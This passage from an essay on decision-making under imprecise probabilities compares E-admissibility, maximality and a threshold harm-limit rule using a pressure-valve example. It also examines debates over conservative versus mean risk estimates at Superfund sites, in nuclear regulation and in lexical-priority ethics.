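| Normal pressure | 30 − 500*q* | 3.5% to 6% | yes | yes | forbid |
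| Full pressure | 100 − 2,500*q* | 2% to 3.5% | yes | yes | forbid |

Low pressure is better than waiting only if the fault probability is below 5%, and better than normal pressure only if the probability is above about 6.7%. No fault probability meets both conditions, so low pressure is never best. It is still maximal, because neither waiting nor normal pressure is better over the whole range, and full pressure is better only below about 3.9%.

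Levi's criterion, E-admissibility, rejects low pressure because it isn't the best option at any fault probability. Walley's criterion, maximality, permits it because no single alternative is better at every fault probability.

If an accident costs 500, full pressure has the highest expected utility at every fault probability in the range, by at least 30. E-admissibility and maximality therefore both select only full pressure, but the threshold rule forbids it. When an accident costs 5,000, the threshold rule permits an option that is not best at any fault probability in the range.

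### The lottery that beats low pressure

Suppose the operator decides at random, with a 40% chance of running at normal pressure and a 60% chance of waiting. If the valve is faulty, the chance of an accident is 40% of 10%, or 4%, the same as at low pressure. The expected benefit is 40% of 30, or 12, compared with 10 at low pressure. This lottery is therefore worth 2 more than low pressure at every fault probability, including those outside the range.

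Pearce proved in 1984 that if one of a finite number of options is not best under any probability distribution, some lottery over the options has a higher expected utility than that option in every state of the world. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane cite this theorem in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*.

How much this counts against low pressure depends on whether the operator can take the lottery. According to Levi, Walley thought it reasonable to assume that people can choose any lottery among their options. Low pressure would then fail both rules, because a single alternative, the lottery, would always beat it. Levi replies that such decisions are exceptional, and that if every decision were like this, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options.

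He rejects low pressure even if she can't take the lottery. Seidenfeld and colleagues make this an axiom called Mixtures, under which an option that fails when all lotteries are available must also fail when they are not. Maximality violates it. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), Bradley called the axiom an odd requirement because he saw no reason why a larger set of options should matter to someone choosing from a smaller one. His point has some force at a plant with a harm limit. If the limit applies to what the operator does after the draw, she is not allowed to run at normal pressure, so she cannot carry out the lottery.

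Levi has another objection to maximality, which doesn't depend on lotteries. Suppose a person knows nothing about whether some hypothesis is true. She can accept a gamble that pays her $55 if it is true and costs her $45 if it is false, accept a gamble that does the reverse, or refuse both. If the hypothesis has a probability of 50%, each gamble is worth $5, and at any other probability one of them is worth more, so refusing is never best. If every payoff from the gambles is reduced by $10, each is worth −$5 at 50%, and refusing is best at that probability. E-admissibility excludes refusing in the first case and allows it in the second. Maximality allows all three options in both cases, because it compares options only in pairs, and no option beats another under every distribution. Levi thinks a rule should treat the two cases differently.

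Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a compromise. They keep a maximal option if the distributions under which it is at least as good as each rival are close enough to one another, and let the decision-maker choose how close. Low pressure is at least as good as waiting if the fault probability is at most 5%, and at least as good as normal pressure if it is at least 6.7%. The gap is 1.7 percentage points, so an operator who accepts a gap of two points would keep low pressure, but one who accepts only one point would not.

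### Where pairwise comparison falls short

The operator can find the maximal options by comparing two at a time, but to find the E-admissible ones she has to compare each option with all the others at once. Schervish and colleagues (2003) examine whether the two methods give the same result once every lottery is available. Walley had shown that they do if the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Any option that is never best then loses, under every distribution in the set, to some lottery over options that are sometimes best. The plant's range meets this condition because it includes both of its endpoints, 2% and 20%.

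Without the condition, the result can fail. In the paper's example, there are three possible states, and the options pay as follows.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The credal set contains distributions in which *p*₁, the probability of state 1, is at most one-third and *p*₂, the probability of state 2, is at most twice *p*₁. It excludes the part of the boundary where *p*₂ is exactly twice *p*₁ and *p*₁ is 0.2 or less.

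The expected utility of C is 0.2 − (2*p*₁ − *p*₂). This is below 0.2, the value of A, unless *p*₂ is exactly twice *p*₁. In that case C ties with A, but *p*₁ is then above 0.2, so B is worth more than either, and C is therefore never best. But no lottery over A and B is better than C for all the probabilities in the set. A alone isn't, because C sometimes ties with it. A lottery with any chance of B is worth less than 0.2 when *p*₁ is below 0.2, and the value of C can be arbitrarily close to 0.2 there. C therefore remains maximal even when every lottery is available.

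If the set also contained the distribution with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, all three options would tie under it and C would be E-admissible. Maximality gives the same results with or without that distribution. This difference has little practical importance, because evidence could hardly show whether a single point on the boundary belongs in the set, but it does show that E-admissibility is more than pairwise comparison with lotteries added. In practice, the two rules are more likely to differ over a short list without lotteries, like the one at the plant.

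### The order of the tests

An operator who wants to combine a harm limit with one of these choice rules has to decide which to apply first. With a tolerance of 1%, the results are:

| Procedure | Options left if an accident costs 5,000 | Options left if an accident costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, then E-admissibility | wait, low | low |
| E-admissibility, then threshold rule | wait | none |
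| Threshold rule, then maximality | wait, low | low |
| Maximality, then threshold rule | wait, low | none |

At an accident cost of 5,000, the threshold rule leaves waiting and low pressure. Of these two, low pressure is better if the fault probability is below 5% and waiting is better if it is above, so both are E-admissible. If the operator applies E-admissibility first, she eliminates low pressure, because normal pressure is better than low pressure below 5% and waiting is better above it. The threshold rule then eliminates normal and full pressure, leaving only waiting. She has rejected low pressure partly because of normal pressure, which she isn't allowed to use.

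At an accident cost of 500, both choice rules select only full pressure. If the operator applies either of them first, the threshold rule then removes her only remaining option. If she starts with the threshold rule, waiting and low pressure remain, and low pressure is better at every fault probability in the range.

Applying the threshold rule before E-admissibility or maximality never leaves fewer options than applying it afterward. An option that is best under some distribution is still best under it after some of its rivals are removed, and the same holds for an option that no single rival beats under every distribution. Applying the threshold first also makes more sense when it limits what the operator may do, because a forbidden option isn't available to her and so shouldn't count against the others.

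Levi has the operator find the E-admissible options first. She may then choose between them by *security*, which he often measures by an option's lowest expected utility. At an accident cost of 5,000, waiting is the most secure of the three E-admissible options, so she waits. At 500, full pressure is the only E-admissible option, so she takes it without considering security.

In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, Levi (1982) defends this order against Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who maximise security among all the options, as in Gamma-maximin. In a choice like that between the two gambles and refusing, they would refuse, because refusing guarantees 0. Levi would take one of the gambles, because refusing is never best. He agrees that refusing is the most secure option, but in his view security matters only when expected utility cannot settle the choice. He also thinks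 that whether to measure security by the worst outcome or by the lowest expectation depends on a person's values and isn't dictated by reason alone.

Levi's procedure is not a good precedent for applying a harm limit as a second step. His security step chooses only among options that have already passed the expected-utility test, so it cannot reject an option that has the highest expected utility under every probability function considered. A limit that protects the plant's neighbours must be able to reject such an option, because the operator's utilities may give too little weight to harm to other people.

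### The threshold rule as a unanimity test

The threshold rule compares an action with a lottery whose probability of harm is exactly ε. For a tolerance of 1%, imagine a bag of 100 balls, one of which would trigger an accident if someone drew it. Writing ℓ for this lottery, the rule becomes:

$$\text{permit } a \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(\text{harm} \mid a) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \ell) \;\text{ for every } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

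If the credal set is again a committee, the threshold rule permits an action only if every member considers it no more dangerous than drawing a ball, so a single dissenter can block it. Maximality rejects an option only if every member agrees that one particular alternative is better, which means a dissenter can save an option.

At the plant, the committee would permit every option if it instead rejected an action only when every member considered it more dangerous than drawing a ball. Full pressure would pass because a member who put the probability of a fault at 2% would put the probability of an accident at exactly 1%.

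A choice rule has to leave the operator at least one option, so it makes sense to keep each option until there is a clear case against it. A harm limit can instead require a clear case for an action before permitting it, if waiting is safe enough, as it is at this plant.

### Testing the rule against Bradley's properties

Bradley asks which properties a reasonable choice rule should have. He distinguishes rules that endorse the options they select from rules that merely reject the others. His example of the second kind is a vegetarian who rejects every dish containing meat. The remaining dishes need not be equally good. The threshold rule is also of the second kind, since it only rejects actions whose upper probability of harm is too high.

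Bradley does not discuss harm limits, so the threshold rule's entries in this table are derived from the rule's definition, assuming that the limit applies to lotteries as well as to single acts.

| Property | Threshold rule | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness: at least one option from any finite list passes | no | yes | yes |
| Non-domination: no option passes if a single alternative beats it under every distribution | no | yes | yes |
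| Contraction consistency: shortening the list never disqualifies an option that stays on it | yes | yes | yes |
| Union consistency: an option that passes on each of two lists passes on the combined list | yes | no | yes |
| Independence: mixing every option with the same further option, in the same proportion, changes no verdicts | no | yes | yes |

The threshold rule satisfies contraction and union consistency because whether it permits an option doesn't depend on which other options are available. It isn't decisive, since it forbids both options if the operator has to choose between normal and full pressure. It also permits dominated options. If an accident costs 500, low pressure is better than waiting at every fault probability in the range, but the rule permits both.

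The rule violates independence because its limit is sharp. It forbids normal pressure but permits a half-and-half mixture of normal pressure and waiting.

E-admissibility violates union consistency, and low pressure is again an example. It is E-admissible when the only alternative is waiting, because it is best if the probability of a fault is 3%. It is also E-admissible when the only alternatives are normal and full pressure, because it is best if that probability is 10%. But it isn't E-admissible when all four options are available. Bradley counts this against E-admissibility and prefers maximality. Levi finds it natural, because selecting an E-admissible option doesn't commit a person to ranking it above the others once and for all. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, similarly argues that robust choice depends on the context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency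 conditions.

Levi's security step also violates contraction consistency. In Bradley's example, a person with no idea how a coin is biased can take £3 for certain or a bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Both are E-admissible, and she takes the £3 because it is more secure. She is then also offered a bet that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. Whatever the bias, at least one of the bets has an expected value above £4, so the £3 is no longer E-admissible. She takes the first bet, because its lowest expected value is 0 and that of the new bet is −£1. Adding an option she doesn't choose has therefore changed her choice between the other two.

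Bradley accepts that maximality is too permissive to be a sufficient condition for a reasonable choice, and treats it only as a necessary one. Suppose the person with the coin can have £1 if the next toss is heads, or one penny for certain plus £1 if the next ten tosses are all heads. The second bet looks much worse, but it has the higher expected value if heads is almost impossible, so it is both maximal and E-admissible.

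Applying the threshold rule first and then maximality avoids some of the threshold rule's faults. The combined procedure respects contraction and union consistency, and it removes any permitted option that another permitted option always beats. It still permits nothing if every option's upper probability of harm exceeds the limit.

It may also leave her with several options, and she then needs another way to decide. The same difficulty arises in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) in putting a value on further evidence. When a rule returns a set of options, the analyst needs a convention for selecting from the set or reporting it to get a single figure.

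## Is a limit on the worst case too conservative?

Suppose a regulator approves a substance only if its upper probability of giving an exposed person cancer is at most 10 in a million. Substance A has a known risk of 8 in a million. Substance B is less well understood. Its risk is 1 in a million with probability 0.9 and 20 in a million with probability 0.1. The regulator approves A and bans B because B's risk could be as high as 20 in a million. But B's average risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 in a million. If a million people have to use one or the other, the ban leads to 8 expected cancers instead of 2.9.

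B is probably the safer of the two, but it fails because nobody is sure how dangerous it is. On the averaging view, the regulator should instead limit the mean probability of harm, weighting each estimate by how likely it is to be correct.

### The case for the average

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, made this argument against US agencies that regulated cancer risks using deliberately high estimates. In their example, one chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second chemical's average risk is 1 in 20,000, so choosing the first to avoid the worst case doubles the average risk.

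Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that risk aversion would not justify her choice, because risk aversion concerns outcomes. A homeowner may sensibly pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, because this replaces a possible large loss with a small certain one. With the chemicals, the only outcomes are cancer and no cancer, so only the probability of cancer matters. Ellsberg's urns also have only two outcomes, and most people still prefer the urn with known proportions. But they aren't told how likely each mixture of balls in the other urn is, whereas the possible risks of the chemicals are given weights of 95% and 5%. The argument for averaging is strongest when such weights are available.

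Upper bounds can also rank dangers in the wrong order. Suppose one substance is twice as dangerous as a second, but assessors overestimate the first's risk by a factor of 2 and the second's by a factor of 10. The safer substance then looks two and a half times as dangerous as the other. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that officials who know the estimates are inflated may start to discount them, each by a different amount.

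Under the averaging view with a tolerance of 1%, the operator of the plant with the doubtful valve would be allowed to run it at normal pressure if her average probability of a fault were 10% or less, even though her probabilities range up to 20%.

### Errors that many decisions share

A regulator who makes many decisions may hope that her errors will cancel out. Suppose she approves 1,000 substances like B, each used by a million people. If their risks are independent, about 100 of them will have the higher risk, and together the 1,000 will cause close to 2,900 cancers. A thousand substances like A would cause about 8,000.

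But the doubt about every substance may come from the same question, such as whether chemicals that cause tumours in mice at high doses also cause them in people at low doses. Then either all 1,000 substances have the lower risk or all have the higher one, so the total is about 1,000 cancers with probability 0.9 and about 20,000 with probability 0.1. The average is still 2,900, but neither possible total is close to it. If the true risks were within the range considered, a limit of 10 in a million on the upper value would have kept the total to about 10,000 at most, whatever the answer to the shared question, which a limit on the mean would not guarantee.

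How much this matters depends on how much worse one large loss is than many small ones. B is better even if the badness of a total grows with its square. The certain 8,000 cancers then score 64 million, and the gamble on B scores 0.1 × 20,000² + 0.9 × 1,000², or about 41 million. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that squaring is reasonable, since it would make one accident that kills 1,000 people as bad as a million separate deaths. They also argue that anyone who thinks large losses deserve extra weight should apply that weight to the losses and leave the probabilities unchanged.

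### Weights without a basis

Calculating a mean requires weights, but rough ones are sometimes enough. B's average risk stays below A's as long as the higher figure has a probability below 37%, so the regulator doesn't have to know whether that probability is 5% or 15%.

The dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene is a harder case. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that when analysts tried two values for each of three assumptions, the highest estimate of its cancer risk was 35,000 times the lowest. If the highest estimate has a probability of 1% and the lowest has a probability of 99%, the average is about 350 times the lowest estimate. If the highest has a probability of only 0.1%, the average is about 36 times the lowest. Evidence that distinguishes 1% from 0.1% would be hard to find, yet the average depends almost entirely on which probability is used.

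Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that no objective way exists to weight the alternatives at some critical steps, such as extrapolating from animals to people. Until biology improves, they say, the only recourse is to ask several experts for subjective probabilities. Their long-range goal is to use averages throughout the assessment. In the meantime, they want scientists to report a range of estimates and judge how likely each one is.

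Limiting the upper probability requires less of the experts than limiting an average, because they only have to say which estimates are plausible, not how much weight each should get. But if they drop the highest estimate, the upper probability may fall a thousandfold, whereas a small change in that estimate's weight changes the average only in proportion.

### Doubtful probabilities and negligible risks

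Philosophers have met the same problem with the precautionary principle, roughly the view that a serious enough threat can justify protective measures before science has fully established that the threat is real. A usable version has to exclude negligible risks, or it would restrict almost everything people do. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, ask how to tell whether a risk is negligible when its probability is uncertain.

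Suppose somebody estimates a substance's cancer risk at one in a billion, but the estimate has only a 1% probability of being correct. Multiplying the two figures gives a risk of one in 100 billion. The less reliable the estimate is, the smaller the risk appears, when it should appear larger. Multiplying the reliability by the probability that the substance is *safe* would instead make doubt lower its apparent safety, but Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer this calculation, other than that it gives the desired answer.

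The alternative is to set separate limits, one for the risk and one for the reliability of the estimate. A risk just under its limit then counts as negligible if its estimate is just reliable enough, while a far smaller risk does not if its estimate is slightly too unreliable. Carter and Peterson find this implausible too. They also ask why one should stop at two limits, since the judgement of reliability may itself be uncertain.

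However, the multiplication gives only one term of an average, which must also include the risk in the other 99% of cases, when the estimate is wrong. If that risk is 1 in 1,000, the average risk is also about 1 in 1,000, roughly a million times the original estimate. Averaging therefore does make unreliable estimates more worrying, provided someone can say what the risk would be if they were wrong.

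Defenders of the precautionary principle can also question whether doubt should always lead to more caution. The effect of doubt depends on whether the estimate is a best guess or already the worst realistic figure. Suppose the operator learns that the report behind her 20% figure was careless. If 20% was the engineer's best guess, she has reason to consider higher figures. But if it was the most pessimistic figure that any evidence supported, the threat is now less credible, and she may have reason to lower the top of her range.

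The threshold rule handles both cases through the credal set, so it needs no separate limit on reliability. But the rule still needs a criterion for which distributions belong in the set, and this criterion produces the same kind of jump. In the guardrail example with four theories, theory D had a posterior of 1% and barely counted as plausible with α at 0.01. If its posterior had been slightly lower, it would have been excluded and the upper probability of harm would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, while the average would hardly have changed. Carter and Peterson argue that the only way to avoid such jumps is to combine all the uncertainty into one measure and optimise it. A regulator who combines the uncertainty but then applies a limit to the result still has a jump at that limit.

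### Upper bounds at Superfund sites

Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, has used a rule much like the threshold rule. Under the programme's 1990 regulations, EPA judges a site by comparing the "excess upper bound lifetime cancer risk" to an individual with a tolerance range from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The harm event is a cancer caused by the site, and the action under judgement is leaving the contamination where it is. According to *Should Environmental Engineers Trust Risk Assessments*, EPA could base a clean-up standard on any point in the range, and its ten regional offices often acted inconsistently.

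An assessor estimates the risk by multiplying several factors, such as a chemical's concentration, how much of it a person takes in and how strongly it causes cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe how EPA made cautious choices at many steps in this process. Estimates of the maximum individual risk assumed that someone spent a lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. When converting doses from mice to people, EPA scaled by surface area instead of weight, which made the estimated risk about 13 times as high. If five independent factors are each set at twice their expected value, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

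The percentiles compound too. Suppose the risk is the product of three independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. The three logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each is 1.645σ above its median, so an assessor who uses all three 95th percentiles ends up 3 × 1.645σ above the median of the sum. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 σ, because high values of one factor often coincide with lower values of another. In standard deviations, the estimate is therefore

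$$\frac{3 \times 1.645\,\sigma}{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma} = 1.645\sqrt{3} \approx 2.85$$

above the median, which is close to the 99.8th percentile. If σ is 1, the estimate is 139 times the median risk, whereas the true 95th percentile is 17 times the median and the mean 4.5 times.

Multiplying the upper ends of the three factors' ranges is a mistake if the assessor was aiming for the 95th percentile. But if she has only a range for each factor and no evidence about how they vary together, all three could be at their highest at once, so the product of the upper ends is the upper probability.

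### How much the estimates overshoot

In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) say EPA had set a target that no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the goal after a clean-up. They argue that EPA's guidance then combined so many cautious assumptions that it required much more thorough clean-ups than the target did. They object that EPA did not follow its own policy, an objection they could make even if the policy were right.

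The agency's simulations suggest that the overshoot was not always large. In an example in EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, analysts calculated the risk 5,000 times with randomly chosen exposures. The standard estimate fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the results, which EPA considered as protective as intended. *Use of Monte Carlo simulation for human exposure assessment at a Superfund site*, from EPA's Philadelphia office, found that for solvents people drank or were exposed to in the shower, the standard estimate of the risk of illnesses other than cancer fell between the 90th and 95th percentiles. However, both analyses used a single value for each chemical's toxicity, so the percentiles reflect differences in exposure but not the uncertainty about how harmful the chemicals are.

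*Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) makes the broadest comparison, covering 141 Superfund sites. EPA's conservative parameter values gave risk estimates 27 times as high as mean values did. With mean values, more than 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where EPA had discretion. The remaining sites, less than 60%, would still have required one, so even an exaggeration of this size often did not change whether a clean-up was required.

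The factor of 27 also mixes the effects of parameters whose true values are unknown with those of parameters that vary between people, such as how much water a person drinks. A cautious value for water intake protects people who drink a lot, and replacing it with the average understates their risk. Averaging over people is therefore harder to defend than averaging over scientific opinions.

Some of the exposed people were also hypothetical. The US General Accounting Office's *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (1993) noted that EPA generally assumed that people might one day live on contaminated land. Viscusi and Hamilton's *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (1997) objected that the agency gave the same weight to a possible future resident of an empty site as to someone already exposed, and the same weight to a risk to one person as to a risk to a large population.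 Issues in Science and Technology's review of their work, *The Superfund Debate*, pointed out that pollution from waste sites often spreads slowly and reaches only a few neighbours, whose health would count for little if risks were weighted by the number of people exposed.

### Finkel's defence of upper bounds

In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, Finkel (1989) agreed that caution could distort priorities but thought critics had failed to separate good assumptions from bad ones. He did not defend worst-case assumptions about exposure that reliable data could refute. An upper confidence limit on a chemical's potency is different because it allows for the possibility that more data will show a higher risk.

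Finkel's example is an experiment in which 5 of 50 rats develop tumours. The best estimate of the probability is 10%, but he says the result is only weak evidence against a probability several times larger. This overstates the case, because if the true probability were 20%, only about 5% of experiments would produce 5 or fewer rats with tumours, and if it were 30%, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would. At the tested dose, the upper limit is about twice the best estimate, though extrapolating to low doses can widen the gap.

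His point about skewed risks is stronger. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of the homes were above that level. A few very high readings pulled up the average. An estimate can therefore look exaggerated, because the truth is probably lower, and still be close to the mean.

This is an argument against using the most likely value or the median, but Nichols and Zeckhauser also reject the most likely value, and the mean they use includes the extreme cases. For a very skewed risk, the mean can even be above the 95th percentile. With a lognormal distribution, this happens when the 95th percentile is more than about 224 times the median, and a limit on the mean is then stricter than the same limit on the 95th percentile.

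Finkel also denied that EPA's figures were always as conservative as their reputation suggested. Assessments often left out indirect exposure, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and treated all people as equally susceptible. EPA had proposed to cut its potency estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 9, but an uncertainty analysis suggested that the agency might have had to raise it by a factor of 1.5 to stay at the 95th percentile. Researchers could compare predictions from animals with cancer rates in people for about two dozen substances, and one group found fairly good agreement on average. Finkel acknowledged that this was a narrow basis for generalising.

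He added that consistently using best estimates ranks uncertain risks wrongly, and that a best estimate contains a value judgement about which kind of error is worse. He proposed that assessors report the whole distribution of possible risks and that officials openly choose how cautious to be. Nichols and Zeckhauser also want assessors to report how likely each estimate is. The remaining disagreement is about whether officials should then use the mean or choose a higher percentile and give reasons for it.

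### Mean estimates for nuclear plants

Nichols and Zeckhauser note that people who think one large disaster is worse than many small ones most often have nuclear power in mind. Yet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted mean estimates for comparing plants with its 1986 safety goals, though it said that analysts should still quantify the important uncertainties where they reasonably could. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that an average person living near a plant already faces. A second goal sets the same percentage for deaths from cancer.

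The mean suits a goal that compares reactor risk with the risk of other accidents, because the figures for other accidents are averages from national statistics. Comparing those averages with an upper bound for reactors would make reactors look worse than they are expected to be. Using the mean is not necessarily lenient, since a small probability that a reactor accident is far more likely than engineers believe can account for much of the mean.

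EPA and the Commission both compare a risk with a limit. A regulator who accepts the argument for averaging can therefore keep a permission rule and apply the limit to the mean instead of the upper value.

### The cost of a robust constraint

For simple planning problems, we can calculate both how often a robust plan fails and what the planner gives up for its extra safety. Suppose again that a cable's load is normally distributed, with a mean of 500 kg and a standard deviation of 20 kg. The planner wants at most a 5% probability of an overload. She doesn't know that the distribution is normal, but she has records of 100 independent days.

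She could treat the records as the true distribution and choose the lowest rating that would have failed on at most 5 of those days. Or she could use a credal set in which the probability of an overload may be up to 4 percentage points higher than in the records, so she could accept at most one recorded failure in 100 days. If she knows the mean and variance exactly, she could instead guard against every distribution that has them.

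| What the planner guards against | Average cable rating | Average true probability of overload | Chance that the plan breaks the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the records | 532 kg | 5.9% | 62% |
| An overload probability up to 4 points higher than in the records | 543 kg | 2.0% | 4% |
| Every distribution with the same mean and variance | 587 kg | below 0.001% | 0 |

The percentages in the first two rows hold for any continuous distribution of loads, but the ratings and the last row depend on the load being normally distributed.

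A planner who trusts the records has a 62% chance of breaking her limit. A cable rated 2% higher reduces that chance to 4%. Guarding against every distribution with the same mean and variance takes another 8% of capacity, and gains very little if the load is normal. In this example, then, robustness itself requires little extra capacity, and most of the increase comes from choosing a very wide set of distributions.

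More data make the limit less conservative only for some sets of distributions. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, point out that a set defined by means and variances stays conservative however many observations the planner collects. She will know the mean and variance more precisely, but many differently shaped distributions will still share them. A set of distributions that lie within a certain distance of the sample's distribution can shrink as the sample grows.

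The calculation assumes that tomorrow's loads come from the same distribution as the records. Scheduling tests by Pourahmadi and colleagues suggest that caution may help if conditions change.

### Harm overestimated, benefit lost, harm moved elsewhere

People who call a limit too conservative may mean that it overestimates harm, that it prevents too much benefit, or that it causes harm somewhere else. These complaints need different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

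If the valve at the plant really has a fault probability of 2%, the upper probability overstates the risk of an accident tenfold at every pressure. At low pressure this makes no difference, because the inflated figure of 0.8% is still within the tolerance. An overestimate matters to a permission rule only if it changes whether an action is permitted, so the average size of the error is a poor guide to its effect. At Superfund sites, the ratio of 27 is evidence that risk was overestimated, but the effect on decisions is better measured by the 40% of sites that would have changed category.

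To measure the lost benefit, we compare what the operator does under the limit with what she would otherwise have done. If she knew that the fault probability was 2%, the rule would permit full pressure, which is worth $50,000 after subtracting the expected cost of a $5 million accident. Because she knows only a range, she runs at low pressure, which is worth $6,000, so not knowing the probability costs her $44,000. But if the true probability is 20%, low pressure loses $30,000 on average and full pressure would have lost $400,000, so the same caution saves her $370,000. In the bandit experiment, the most cautious guardrails also kept agents alive but left them with little reward.

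Forbidding an option can shift harm elsewhere if people replace it with something worse. If a regulator bans one pesticide, farmers will use more of another. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that this problem is especially likely with new products, because assessors have to guess how people will use them and tend to guess high, while the older products they would replace often go unassessed. Viscusi, in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, argues that policies based on conservative assessments can make some market failures worse. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* warns that overreacting to small, ambiguous risks can take resources away from larger, known ones.

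EPA came close to such a case in 1985, when it decided to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. It estimated that the tighter limit would reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous lead levels by 150,000 and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Critics objected that refiners would probably add more benzene, which causes cancer. The estimates of the two risks were hard to compare because EPA had made them differently. For benzene, it had extrapolated from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to a few parts per *billion*. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had found at or near current levels, and its estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59.

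The exaggerated benzene risk could have blocked the measure, but EPA went ahead. Even the conservative estimate for emissions from service stations was fewer than four cancers a year, and further analysis had suggested that the measure would probably reduce benzene emissions overall, because leaded petrol was damaging the catalytic converters that removed benzene from exhaust fumes.

A more accurate estimate of the benzene risk would have made the comparison fairer, but a regulator who looked only at benzene would still have missed the children exposed to lead. The threshold rule also misses harm from other sources if the harm event covers only harm from the proposed action. At the plant, waiting has an accident probability of 0. But if customers would start old boilers whenever the plant was idle, and those boilers had a 3% probability of a serious accident, waiting would be more dangerous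 than running at normal pressure, which has an upper probability of 2%. The test would include this risk only if the operator defined the harm event to cover accidents at her customers' premises, and waiting would then also fail at a tolerance of 1%.

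## Does the rule ignore benefits?

Whether the rule permits an action depends only on the action's upper probability of harm, so a regulator who follows it can lose large benefits even if her estimates of harm are accurate. She can still consider benefits when she sets the limit and when she chooses among the permitted actions.

### Where benefits can enter

Suppose the plant with the doubtful valve had one more pressure setting, with a 5.5% chance of an accident if the valve is faulty. Its upper probability of harm would be 0.055 × 0.20 = 1.1%. At a tolerance of 1%, the threshold rule would forbid this setting whether it brought in $20,000 or $20 billion.

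Because the rule ignores benefits, it can also be too lenient. It permits low pressure because the upper probability of harm is 0.8%, and it would still do so if running the plant earned nothing and the operator was putting her neighbours at risk for no purpose. It also doesn't rank two settings with upper probabilities of 0.8% and 0.99%, even if the safer one is more profitable.

A second step can correct this leniency. After the rule removes the forbidden options, the operator can compare the benefits and expected costs of the rest, so she won't run a plant that earns nothing. But this step cannot bring back a forbidden option. If an accident costs 500, the rule still forbids full pressure, although full pressure is then the best option at every fault probability in the range.

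Benefits can also influence the tolerance. A regulator might allow 1% for plants that heat hospitals and 0.1% for plants that make garden ornaments. This works if the benefits within each class are similar, but an unusually valuable action still faces the limit for its class. The regulator could set a separate tolerance for every action according to its benefits, but then she would have to decide case by case how much benefit justifies a given harm, which a limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

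### Harms that should not be traded

Some people think no benefit *should* justify a forbidden action. In ethics, one consideration has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second can outweigh the first, just as no later letter can move a word starting with B ahead of one starting with A in a dictionary. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) gives the example of Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, whatever good it would do.

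The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises a more limited defence by Stephen Gardiner. He would choose the option with the best worst case only if four conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the threats are realistic, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the decision-makers care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees. When the last condition holds, ignoring benefits sacrifices little that the decision-makers value. The defence does not cover the harder cases, where people care a great deal about what they would give up.

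Huemer asks what lexical priority implies when nobody is sure whether an action will do the forbidden kind of harm. If any chance of the harm rules an action out, almost everything is forbidden, but if only certainty does, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is a probability limit between 0 and 1, above which no benefit can justify the action.

Huemer objects that a limit gives odd results for combinations of actions. Suppose the operator has two plants, each with its own doubtful valve, and can run both at low pressure. Each plant has an upper probability of an accident of 0.8%, so if the valves fail independently, the upper probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%. At a tolerance of 1%, she may run either plant whatever she does with the other, but she may not run both if that is judged as one action. Huemer thinks that if each of two actions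 is appropriate whether or not she takes the other, doing both must be appropriate too.

One reply is to apply the limit to everything a person does, so that running the first plant uses up most of the risk allowed for the second. Huemer gives criminal trials as a counterexample. If a court system convicts a million people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent, it will punish about 100 innocent people. A limit on the chance of punishing even one innocent person would therefore rule out almost any court system in a large society. If the limit covers only what each person does, a juror who has convicted before may need stronger proof than a juror in the same trial who has not.

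Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%. So a limit on individual risk must at least be combined with a limit on the number of victims.

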